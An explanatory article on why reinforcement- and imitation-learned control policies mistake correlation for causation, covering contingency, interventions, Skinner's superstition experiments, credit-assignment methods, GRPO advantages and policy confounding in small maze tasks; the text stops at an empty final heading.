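# After or because: how learned control policies mistake sequence for cause

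## What separates an event that follows an action from one the action causes?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but for many robots, driving systems and game-playing programs, a computer now learns them. It does this either by trying actions and adjusting to the resulting reward (reinforcement learning) or by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations (imitation learning). Both methods learn from sequences of observations, actions and what came next. These sequences record the order of events, but the causes have to be inferred, so a policy can end up depending on a causal link that does not exist.

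A robot arm sits on a bench with a lever and a lamp. A timer flashes the lamp every ten seconds, and the lever isn't connected to anything. The robot's observation is the camera image, and its two possible actions are to press the lever or keep still. Its designers give it one point of reward for each flash the camera picks up. They want a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counted for less. The arm presses the lever, and a few seconds later the lamp flashes. It presses again, and the lamp flashes again. After a few hundred rounds, the policy may press the lever constantly, and the return will look fine because the flashes come at the same rate whatever the arm does.

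Such a task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and both the probability of each next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a stockroom manager who checks the stock each day, decides whether to buy more, and takes a profit by evening. If the profit averages 0.1 a day, and each day counts for nine tenths as much as the day before, the return, or weighted total, is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. In the lamp task, the state has to include the position of the timer, which determines when the next flash comes. The timer is outside the camera's view, so the robot observes only part of the state.

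### How B can follow A without A causing it

Lander University's *False Cause*, a page from an introductory logic course, defines the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this") as arguing that one event caused another merely because the other came later. The conclusion may still be true, since a lever with a working wire would give the same first flash, but order alone doesn't establish it. In a policy, the equivalent of this fallacy is a change in behaviour rather than an argument. Pressing becomes more probable because reward came after it, whether or not the press contributed to the reward.

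Chance is the simplest reason an event might follow an action that didn't cause it. Some flashes will come just after a press, and over a few trials most of them may. Psychologists saw the same thing in pigeons that were fed on a timer, regardless of what the birds did.

A common cause is harder to rule out. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, but changing the barometer's reading does not bring on a storm; a drop in air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical example. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company often fall ill on the same nights because they eat together. Tainted food turns up on 10% of nights and gives each of them an 80% chance of illness; on other nights the chance is 10%. She is therefore ill on 43% of the nights when he is ill and on only 12% of the nights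 when he is well, although his illness does not cause hers. A common cause that makes two events occur together in this way, even if neither causes the other, is called a confounder.

Regular schedules can also make one event follow another without being caused by it. The cock crows and the sun rises. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London leave work a moment later, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) adapts from Bertrand Russell. More data will not expose the error of inferring a cause, because the pattern never breaks. The time of day is arguably a common cause of both events, but it is easy to leave out of a log. Slow trends have a similar effect over longer periods. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high years for one tend to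 be high years for the other, even though they seem to have no common cause.

The agent's own habits can also make an event regularly follow an action that doesn't cause it. Suppose the arm sits on wheels, and its policy always presses the lever and then drives to the charging dock. The battery level rises after every press. The drive to the dock causes the rise, but because the robot has always done both, it cannot tell from its data which action is responsible.

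A policy can also make the reverse error and treat an effect of an action as the reason to perform it. For example, the lever might have an indicator that glows while the arm holds the lever down. If an expert holds the lever for long stretches in a recording, the glow coincides almost perfectly with pressing, and a policy trained to imitate the expert may press when the indicator glows and otherwise do nothing. A car's brake light can mislead a policy trained on driving data in the same way.

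### What time order settles

The order of events is good but limited evidence of what caused what. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) starts from the principle that a cause does not come after its effect. Rewards and next states arrive after the action, so they cannot have caused it. This holds even for a worker who turns up on Monday for Friday's pay, because the worker acts on an expectation already present on Monday. If a press and a flash are linked, the press may cause the flash, the flash may cause the press, or something else may cause both. When a reliable clock shows that the press came first, the flash cannot have caused it, but the other two explanations remain possible.

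The clock also has to be fine enough. If a log has one row per second, a press at 0.2 seconds and a glow at 0.3 seconds land in the same row, so the log doesn't show which came first. Schulte and Poupart mention driving data in which braking and the brake light share a time index for this reason. Sensor delays can even reverse the order. If the software stamps each camera frame on arrival, a slow camera can make an event appear in the log after its own consequences. Even with perfect timestamps, a policy can still mistake the effect for the cause when an action lasts for many rows. The indicator lights up after the arm first pushes the lever down but before all the later moments when the arm is still pressing, so in most rows of the log the effect precedes the action.

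### Contingency

A better measure than order compares what happens with the action to what happens without it. Psychologists call the difference contingency:

contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

If we divide the robot's day into eight-second trials that start at random moments, a lamp that flashes every ten seconds will light in about 80% of them, whether or not the robot presses the lever. The contingency, which is the difference between the rates with and without a press, is then 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If the lamp had lit in 80 of 100 trials with a press and 30 of 100 without, the contingency would be 0.5. The rate with a press is the same in both cases, so by itself it is not evidence of the lever's effect. A policy that presses on every trial never observes the rate without a press.

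People and animals can learn the difference. In *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, participants tilted a faulty vending machine left or right, and each tilt dropped its own snack with probability 0.2. One snack also fell with probability 0.2 when the participant had done nothing for a second, so its contingency was zero. The other never fell unprompted, so its contingency was 0.2. Anyone who attended only to what followed a tilt would have rated the two tilts alike. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* offers a closer parallel to the lamp. Neuroscientists trained mice to press a lever for food, then disconnected the lever and delivered food at random, every 80 seconds on average. After eight days the mice pressed significantly less than on the first day, though they went to the food tray as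 often as before.

*Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) lists two influences on such learning, besides contingency, on which psychologists broadly agree: animals learn sooner when the outcome follows closely in time, and in fewer trials when the trials are far apart. An outcome can also follow closely by coincidence. Harris and Gallistel also use a measure that works when events aren't divided into clear trials. They divide the rate of food during a signal by the overall rate of food; when the ratio is 1, the signal carries no information about when food will come. The lamp flashes six times a minute while the arm presses and six times a minute overall, so its ratio is 1.

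Contingency has a serious weakness of its own because it can be large even without a causal link. Imagine that a timer controls the lamp and the lever does nothing, but the person at the lever can hear the timer click just before it fires and enjoys pressing at that moment. If the day is divided into one-second slots, the lamp flashes in every slot with a press and in no slot without one, so the contingency is 1, the highest possible value.

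### Seeing an action and setting it

The solution is to distinguish two probabilities that sound the same in ordinary language. P(o given a) is the share of cases with outcome *o* among those in which action *a* occurred. P(o given do(a)) is the share of cases that would have outcome *o* if someone set the action to *a*, so that its usual causes no longer determined it, without directly changing anything else. Setting an action in this way is called an intervention, and the *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

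For the person who hears the timer, P(flash given press) is 1. If a stranger presses the lever in a slot chosen without regard to the timer, the lamp flashes one time in ten, so P(flash given do(press)) is 0.1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general case. When a hidden event of probability *p* fully determines both the action and the outcome, the probability of the outcome is 1 if the action is observed and *p* if the action is imposed by intervention. Schulte and Poupart give an everyday example, in which illness is common among people who visit the doctor, but making someone visit does not make them ill.

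In those examples the action has no effect. A confounder can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect that is real, as in a clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe. Age runs evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0 the youngest 40% would recover. Treatment 1 is worse by an adjustable amount; set it so that only the youngest 20% would recover. For 1,000 patients this gives:

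| How patients get their treatment | Recover on treatment 0 | Recover on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians choose by age | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Everyone gets the same one | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| A coin decides | about 200 of 500 (40%) | about 100 of 500 (20%) |

A learner given only the physicians' records, without the ages, would estimate that treatment 1 is 25 percentage points better, when it is actually 20 points worse.

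The last row of the table shows why random choice helps, and the algebra is short. Let *u* stand for the background circumstances that bear on the outcome, here the patient's age. Then

P(o given a) = Σ P(o given a, u) · P(u given a)

P(o given do(a)) = Σ P(o given a, u) · P(u)

where both sums run over all values of *u*. The only difference is in the weights. The records average over the kind of patient who tends to get treatment *a*, while the intervention averages over all patients. When a coin picks the treatment, the choice carries no news about age, P(u given a) equals P(u), and the two lines become the same. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) accordingly describes confounding as the gap between the two probabilities. It names randomised trials as one way to close the gap and statistical adjustment as another, with the catch that adjustment usually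 needs a causal diagram which somebody has to assume in advance.

A coin does nothing about chance. With five presses and five non-presses, the useless lever will come out ahead about one time in three.

### Which training data give this protection

Data from an agent's own exploration (trying actions other than the one it currently rates best) are the most favourable kind. Schulte and Poupart argue that P(o given a) and P(o given do(a)) are equal in this setting, because the learning agent chose the actions itself and has access to everything that went into the choice. Their example is a hockey player who shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores if the player is fit and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is fit half the time. A coach who cannot see the player's health finds that half of all shots go in and orders more, but only one in four of the ordered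 shots scores. The player does not make this mistake, because they know when an injury is holding them back.

Randomness is therefore sufficient but not strictly necessary, because a record that contains the reasons for each action also suffices. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove this in *WhatIf* for robots that handle objects. An object's mass and friction can stay hidden without harm if whoever or whatever chose the actions used only information in the record. Schulte and Poupart consider records of expert Go games safe on similar grounds, since both the players and the learner can see the whole board.

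Logs of other people's decisions usually fail this condition. The physician saw the patient's age and the lever-presser heard the click, but neither fact was recorded. According to *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), standard methods for learning from fixed logs assume there is no such confounding, and their estimates of a policy's performance are biased when there is. If a policy always takes the same action, the equality may hold for that action, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the data contain no evidence about the alternatives.

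All of these guarantees apply to the conditions under which the data were collected. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Yang and colleagues note that learned models of physical scenes often predict poorly when masses, friction or the layout of objects change. Random presses on the first bench can show that the lever does nothing there. On another bench the same lever might stop a conveyor belt, so a habit of pressing it that was harmless on the first bench would have consequences.

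## How can a coincidental reward teach a useless action?

When a reward happens to arrive just after a useless action, many learning rules make that action more likely. The agent then repeats the action, so the next reward is more likely to arrive just after it too. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that this loop explained some odd habits in pigeons. Later experiments gave evidence against his explanation for pigeons, but it fits some simple learning programs exactly.

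### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes hungry birds that spent a few minutes a day in a cage with a food hopper. A clock swung the hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed actions so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as though lifting an invisible bar. None of these actions had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

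Skinner's explanation was that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the hopper appeared. If the next meal comes soon enough, the bird is probably doing the same thing again, which strengthens the habit further. Fifteen seconds between meals worked well, and a minute worked much less well. Skinner gave two reasons for this. Birds behave in much the same way just after a meal and more variably later, so an early second meal is more likely to follow the same act. A long gap also leaves time for many unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit.

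Skinner claimed that conditioning depends only on the "order and proximity of response and reinforcement". On this view, a causal link matters only because it makes the reward come soon after the action. One bird, which received food once a minute, began hopping from side to side. After Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out. The hopping returned when feeding resumed. After the habit was extinguished a second time, however, the same feeding schedule produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hopping never returned.

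Skinner's published evidence was limited. Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that Skinner reported neither the number of sessions nor how close in time each response was to the food.

### What closer observation found

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between meals. Four pigeons received 64 meals in each daily session, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds, regardless of what they did. Their behaviour settled into two classes. "Interim activities", such as quarter turns and wing-flapping, filled the time soon after a meal, when another was unlikely. A "terminal response", in nearly every case pecking at the wall that held the feeder, began later and usually continued until the food came.

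If Skinner was right, the act that most often coincided with food should have become more frequent. For the first few sessions, that act in three of the four birds was holding the head in the feeder opening, which they did more than anything else. They then abruptly stopped and pecked the wall instead. One of them, Bird 49, switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, after about 450 meals, and had not pecked in the earlier sessions. Coincidence with food therefore did not keep the birds holding their heads in the feeder, and it could not have built up the pecking that replaced this habit.

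Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that food at predictable times brings out a species' existing food-related behaviour, such as pecking in pigeons, though they did not think this explained every case. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas disputed the emphasis on pecking. Across nine experiments, their birds seldom pecked. Most of them stepped, bobbed their heads and bumped their breasts along the feeder wall, in such similar ways that coincidental reward seemed an unlikely cause.

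Timberlake and Lucas also trained two birds to peck and two to turn in circles for food, then switched to delivering food on a timer, so that the trained act would often come just before a meal by coincidence. The trained act soon faded, and the usual wall-directed behaviour replaced it. In another experiment, approaching the feeder wall cancelled the next meal. All four birds still developed the habit of approaching it, although the habit later declined in three of them. Consequences therefore had some influence, but they acted on behaviour that the feeding itself had brought out.

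Coincidence may still occasionally create a habit. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) reviewed the later work in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* and found such effects rare and short-lived. In one study, 20 students had three levers that didn't affect the rewards, and only three students developed consistent superstitions. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also concluded that closeness in time between an action and a reward isn't enough to maintain a habit if the reward is equally likely without the action. This is consistent with the earlier finding that mice gradually pressed a disconnected lever less.

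A pigeon brings evolved feeding habits to the cage, but a simple learning program may have only its update rule. A programmer can easily write a rule that works just as Skinner thought pigeons did.

### A learner with two actions

Consider a program that can go left or right. On each step it has one chance in five of receiving food, worth one point, whichever way it goes. It stores a value for each action, starting at 0, and always takes the action with the higher value. If the values are equal, it tosses a coin. After each step it updates the value of the action it took:

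new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

The 0.1 is the learning rate. One possible run looks like this:

| Step | Action | Food | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | left | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | left | yes | 0.100 | 0 |
| 4 | left | no | 0.090 | 0 |
| 5 | left | no | 0.081 | 0 |
| 6 | left | no | 0.073 | 0 |
| 7 | left | no | 0.066 | 0 |
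| 8 | left | yes | 0.159 | 0 |

The first food raises the value of left to 0.1. Each step without food then multiplies that value by 0.9, so it shrinks but never reaches 0. Since the value of right stays at exactly 0, the program never tries right again. In half of all runs, the first food would follow right instead, and the program would never try left again.

The program's value for left is roughly correct. It ends up fluctuating around 0.2, which is how often food follows left. Its value for right is 0 but should also be 0.2. The program therefore behaves as if the contingency were 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, when it is actually 0, and it never collects the data that would correct this.

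Occasional random choices keep the program from repeating one action indefinitely. Suppose that on one step in ten it ignores its values and tosses a coin. It then takes the neglected action about once in 20 steps. Ten tries, or about 200 steps, bring that action's value to roughly 0.13 on average, and it continues to rise towards 0.2. The two values still don't settle at the same level, even though the choice makes no difference. A fixed learning rate gives extra weight to recent outcomes, so each value keeps fluctuating, typically by about 0.09 in either direction, and the action with the higher value changes over time.

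When neither action carries a penalty, a false preference doesn't reduce the program's score. Suppose instead that each move left subtracts 0.05 points. Without random choices, the program usually abandons left immediately, because one try without food lowers left's value to −0.005, while right's is still 0. But if food follows the first try, left's value rises to 0.095. It would then take 11 steps in a row without food to push it below 0, or a few more once the value has grown. When food comes at random, such a streak usually occurs within a few hundred steps, and the program switches to right permanently. If a timer delivers food on exactly every fifth step, the streak never occurs, and the program keeps moving left and losing the 0.05 points each time.

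Random choices help here too, but slowly. After the penalty is subtracted, left is worth 0.15 and right is worth 0.2. This gap is smaller than the usual fluctuation in the values, so the program still goes left for long stretches. Plain averages would be steadier than values updated with a fixed learning rate, but the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 500 tries of each action. The neglected action is tried once in 20 steps, so 500 tries would take about 10,000 steps.

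### An agent that waits in the corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, found a similar habit in a neural network that learned to play a simple video game, Invest. The player can give three points to the Green Banker, a character who disappears and returns 30 time steps later with five points. The payout comes wherever the player is standing, so it is best to wait beside the banker's spot and invest again at once.

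All five trained agents invested with the Green Banker, ran to a corner on the far side of the board and waited there until the banker returned, then ran back and repeated the sequence. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The trip lowered the score by delaying each new investment. Bontrager and colleagues assume that an agent had wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the points arrived. Training preserved the investing because the reward depended on it, but there was little pressure to remove the trip.

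They also noticed that the run to the corner takes about as long as the payout, so the agent's position may have worked as a clock that predicted when the points would come. This doesn't conflict with the first explanation. Arriving in the corner can predict the payout well without causing it, and the agent's mistake is to make the trip. Some such false associations persist despite steady exploration because the agent's own habits keep producing evidence for them.

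### How learning rules give credit to earlier actions

The payout in Invest arrives long after the action that earned it. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment. A common approach is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent estimates a value for each state, meaning the return it expects from there on. After every step it compares this estimate with what it has just learned:

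error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

Here γ (gamma) is the discount on later rewards. The basic method uses the error to correct only the value of the state the agent has just left. If all values start at 0 and the reward comes only at the end, credit moves back one step per run. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, note that a task of 100 steps therefore needs about 100 runs before the first state receives any credit.

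Eligibility traces are faster. Each action leaves a trace that starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γ times λ (lambda) on every later step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. When an error occurs, every earlier action receives a share of it in proportion to its remaining trace. An action taken *k* steps earlier gets

(γλ)^k

of full credit. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the factor is 0.891. An action one step back gets 0.89 of full credit, an action ten steps back gets about 0.32, and an action 50 steps back gets 0.003. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy, usually weights its errors in the same way.

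The formula measures Skinner's order and proximity, not whether the action helped produce the reward. Suppose a robot opens a hatch that releases food, then spins in a circle for ten steps before the food arrives. The last step of the spin gets full credit, and opening the hatch gets about a third as much.

The rule still works in many tasks because the credit can be negative. If the robot spins without opening the hatch, the food that its value estimates predicted doesn't come, and the negative error counts against the spinning. Over many varied runs, the credit and blame for a useless action tend to cancel out. According to Li and colleagues, the standard methods update the policy in the right direction on average, but irrelevant actions close to the reward make the updates noisier. The agent may therefore change its behaviour before the noise has cancelled out, as the two-action program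 does after a single meal.

### Separating an action's effect from luck

The simplest remedy is to average over more experience before each update to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained to play a team sports game, where all agents on a team receive the same reward or penalty. An agent may therefore be rewarded for a useless action because a teammate scored a moment later. The developers considered these agents "susceptible to superstition" and raised the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update. This helps if lucky rewards are equally likely after any action, but not if the agent always does the same thing or the coincidence has a regular cause.

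Another remedy is to score an action by its advantage, the difference between the return expected after it and the return the policy normally gets from that state. A lever with no effect on the reward has an advantage of 0. But estimating both returns requires data that include the alternative actions. The locked-in program would calculate an advantage of −0.2 for going right, although the true figure is 0.

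Developers of language models often estimate advantages from a group of attempts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model answers the same question several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this calculation treats lucky guesses. A correct answer's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones. The only correct answer in a group of 16 gets √15, or about 3.87, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1.

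For a hard proof, a single success may reflect rare good reasoning that deserves the extra weight. On a question with four options, guessing would produce an average of four correct answers in 16, yet a lone success still gets a weight of 3.87. If a model can reason its way to the answer one time in ten and guesses otherwise, it is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its correct answers are guesses. Wang and colleagues find the same problem in models that search for information, because a run full of redundant searches gets the same reward as an efficient one if the final answer matches.

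The alternative gives every correct answer the same weight, however rare it is in its group. This raised a small model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6. Equal weighting stops the method from amplifying rare guesses, but a correct guess still receives as much credit as a sound derivation.

Rewards in language-model training can even be assigned by coin flip, so that a correct answer is no more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of a model, saved earlier and later in its original training, and trained both on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 percentage points in accuracy over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. Results varied widely between runs. When the earlier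 version had written the answers, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but accuracy in its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%.

The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so Mao and colleagues suggest that some random updates strengthened useful behaviour the model could already produce. Researchers disagree about the mechanism and how general the effect is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse. The pigeons are a loose parallel, since in both cases the effect of rewards unrelated to behaviour depended heavily on what the learner already tended to do.

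Hindsight methods start from the outcome and work backwards. In the version that Li and colleagues describe as hindsight credit assignment, the agent compares two probabilities:

P(action given the state and what happened later) / P(action given the state)

If a robot presses a useless lever half the time, half of the lamp's flashes follow a press, so the ratio of these two frequencies is 1 and the press earns no credit. A ratio above 1 means that the action is more common in runs with that outcome than in runs overall. The method assumes that the agent can estimate both probabilities well and that the chosen description of later events distinguishes the cases that matter. Related methods subtract the part of the return that later events explain, provided those events carry no information about the action.

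Counterfactual credit compares what happened in a run with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and had the same luck. In an example from Li and colleagues, a fair coin gives 100 points or nothing, and a separate action adds one point. With ordinary trials, the one-point effect would reach twice its standard error after about 20,000 trials with the action and 20,000 without it. Replaying the same coin toss in a simulator, with and without the action, shows a difference of exactly one point in a single comparison.

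Most outcomes depend on several actions, so Li and colleagues replay a run repeatedly, each time replacing a different set of actions with others the policy might have taken. They divide the difference in return among the actions using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each player's contribution over the possible teams. An action that has no effect on the outcome gets zero, and the shares add up to the total difference.

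### The skill-versus-luck test

Li and colleagues tested this method in a task designed to separate skill from luck. Each run lasts 100 steps, with two actions available at each step. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the agent earns one point if its final action is correct and nothing otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin toss at the second step decides whether the agent gets a reward of about the same size, and its later actions have no effect. An agent that has learned the correct final action earns twice as much on average on the skill branch as on the luck branch.

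Before the agent has learned the right final action on the skill branch, each branch yields a reward in half of its runs, because an agent acting at random gets that action right half the time. The ordinary advantage of the first action is therefore zero on either branch. This correctly describes random play, but it gives the skill branch no extra credit for a reward that the agent could learn to earn every time. Of the methods compared under random play, only the counterfactual one gave the first action more credit on a successful skill run than on a lucky one. Only that method and the ordinary advantage gave zero credit to the irrelevant final action on the luck branch.

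Li and colleagues then trained agents with their own method, PPO, REINFORCE (an older method that weights actions by the return that follows them), and eight other credit-assignment methods. They ran each condition 50 times. A training run counted as a success if the agent chose the right action with a probability above 0.9, wherever the choice mattered, for 200 attempts at the task in a row.

Without added noise, several of the older methods matched the new one or did slightly better. Hindsight credit assignment failed even then, because both branches end with the same observation, which gives no information about which branch the agent chose.

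Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward changed the ranking of the methods. Over 100 steps, this noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ by less than half a point. PPO and REINFORCE failed, the other older methods got worse, and the counterfactual method had the highest success rate. Its replays reuse the recorded noise wherever they match the original run, so much of the noise cancels out in the comparison.

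Li and colleagues argue that the older methods struggle because of what each one uses as a sign of causation. Discounting and traces rely on closeness in time, which is a poor guide when the first of 100 actions matters and most of the rest don't. Methods that train a network to predict the return from the record of a run can fail to separate the agent's influence from the environment's randomness. Hindsight methods evaluate one action at a time and can miss what later actions contribute together. In a companion task where only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, the counterfactual method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

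These results depend on a simulator that can return to an earlier state and continue from there. The older methods did not use such replays. The new method also assumes that the random influences on different steps are independent. Each replay takes as many simulated steps as a normal run. These extra steps were worthwhile in the skill-versus-luck task because the agent needed far fewer runs. In another task, with 16 replays per run, the method learned in fewer runs but didn't save simulated steps overall. A robot in a workshop can't return to the same moment with the same gust of wind, so it would need a sufficiently accurate model of the world to make the comparison.

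Even with a perfect simulator, the credit an action receives depends on which alternative the researcher compares it with. Li and colleagues examined a 13-step run in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When they compared the agent with one that behaved randomly, nearly every step received a similar share of the credit, because a random agent would probably have got any of them wrong. The steps after the door received almost no credit when the comparison was an agent that already knew how to walk to the goal but ignored walls.

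## Why can an agent that runs its own experiments still learn false causes?

A reinforcement learning agent can mistake a correlation for a cause, even though it chooses its own actions and sees what follows, which is much like running experiments. More experience usually exposes a lucky coincidence, provided the agent keeps trying the alternatives. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* counts the ability to act and the order of events as the two most powerful sources of information about causes. An agent that explores for itself also has access to the reasons for its choices, which the physicians' records lacked.

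To rule out false causes, though, the agent would also have to keep varying its actions, observe everything that affects the outcome, and visit every situation where it will later have to act. Agents tend to fall short on all three. Training is meant to settle on the best actions found so far, so the actions vary less as training succeeds, and the program with two actions stopped varying them after a single meal. Sensors miss some causes, such as the air pressure behind a barometer reading. An agent with a good policy also avoids most of the places it could go, because they are out of the way or because something bad once happened there.

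An agent that varies its actions still does not directly control everything it observes. A robot can choose to turn left, but it changes its location only through a series of such choices. If those choices always depend on some earlier event in the same way, the location and the event will always go together, and the agent will never run the experiment that would separate them.

### The Frozen T-Maze

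Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a small simulated maze in which this happens. The agent starts at the left end and sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel to the far end, which has a green goal at the top and a purple goal at the bottom. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns one point, reaching the other loses one point, and each step loses 0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes a stack of recent observations, so it can remember the signal.

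Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal all the way to the goals. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green, so it can choose the goal from its location alone.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the plain maze and regularly tested them in a version with a patch of ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa, but the signal, goals and rewards stay the same. The return, averaged over ten runs, at first rose in both mazes. As the agents settled on fixed paths, their return fell in the icy maze, although they still did well in the plain one. An agent that had seen green and then slipped onto the lower path could no longer choose the right goal. An exploring agent could easily have followed the same route in the plain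 maze, so the ice did not take the agent anywhere new.

To check that the agents were ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues changed green to purple in the stack of observations, left everything else the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it made a large difference in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, by which time the signal mattered only at the start. The agents had learned the correct rule, which was to use the signal near the goals, and then lost it with further training.

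### A description that works only under one policy

A network that controls an agent can ignore some of its input variables, and the ones it keeps are its state representation. The representation is Markov if, for every state and every action, these variables predict the reward and their own next values as well as the full record would. In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation is the signal and the current location.

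Suau and colleagues define a weaker condition called π-Markov, where π is the agent's policy. The predictions have to be right only in the states that π visits and for the actions that π takes there. Under the optimal policy, the location alone meets this condition from the first step. If the policy never moves the agent, the agent always gets the same reward in the same place, so the representation can even be empty.

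They say that a policy confounds a representation Φ if, for some state *s* and action *a*,

reward given Φ(s) and a ≠ reward given do(Φ(s)) and a

or if the same mismatch appears in the predicted next state. The left side is what the agent experiences while it follows its policy. The right side is what could happen if someone set the kept variables from outside, so that any state with those values was possible. An agent that reaches the green goal under the optimal policy always gets one point. An agent that someone places at the green goal may gain or lose a point, depending on the signal. This false association, created by the agent's own settled behaviour, is policy confounding. Suau and colleagues prove that it is present whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable that the smallest Markov representation needs.

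Simple arithmetic shows why good policies are prone to this. Suppose that the two signals are equally common and that the agent takes the matching path with probability *p*. Then the signal was green on a fraction *p* of the agent's trips along the upper path. If the agent moves at random, *p* is 0.5 and its location gives no information about the signal. If *p* is 0.99, an agent that chooses its goal by location is right on 99% of runs and averages 0.98 points at the goal, before any penalty for steps. Remembering the signal could add at most 0.02 points, and at *p* = 1 it adds nothing. If someone instead puts the agent on the upper path regardless of the signal, the signal will have been green half the time, whatever *p* is.

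This process doesn't need a lucky reward to start, because the correlation gets stronger as the agent gets better at its task. A fixed policy can also lead the agent to rely on variables that are irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can work out where it is from the number of steps taken, so it can use a timer instead of observing its location. Suau and colleagues believe this explains earlier reports of game-playing agents that relied on the game's timer or on clouds in the background. The agents that waited in the corner for the banker may have used their own position in a similar way.

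Such habits save memory and computation, and they do no harm as long as the agent stays on its usual routes. Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that takes a corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy instead of coffee.

### Older experience and random moves

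PPO is an on-policy method, so each update uses only experience from the current policy. Deep Q-networks (DQN) are off-policy. They estimate each action's Q-value, the return expected after taking it, and train on past steps sampled from a replay buffer, so experience from earlier policies continues to influence the network.

Suau and colleagues compared PPO and DQN in the T-Maze and two other small tasks. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the other end. The test version starts the agent near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent normally travels along the top row of a grid, and the test version forces it onto the bottom row. PPO agents did badly in all three test versions, while DQN agents continued to do well long after they had settled on a policy.

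The problem can occur even with full observation. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, so it doesn't have to remember anything. It can still learn to ignore the row, because the row never changes under its usual policy.

DQN's advantage depended on the size of its replay buffer. In the T-Maze, a buffer of 100,000 steps preserved the correct behaviour, but performance on the ice declined when the buffer held only the latest 10,000. Even with the small buffer, DQN avoided this decline if it continued to choose random actions on 10% of steps. PPO also avoided it when random actions replaced 20% of its own. These random actions also helped in Diversion but were not enough in Key2Door.

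All three tasks use tiny grids designed to expose the problem, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often it occurs in realistic settings. But the experiments show that an agent can choose every action itself, reach the best possible score in training and still depend on a false association.

### Two warnings from 2021

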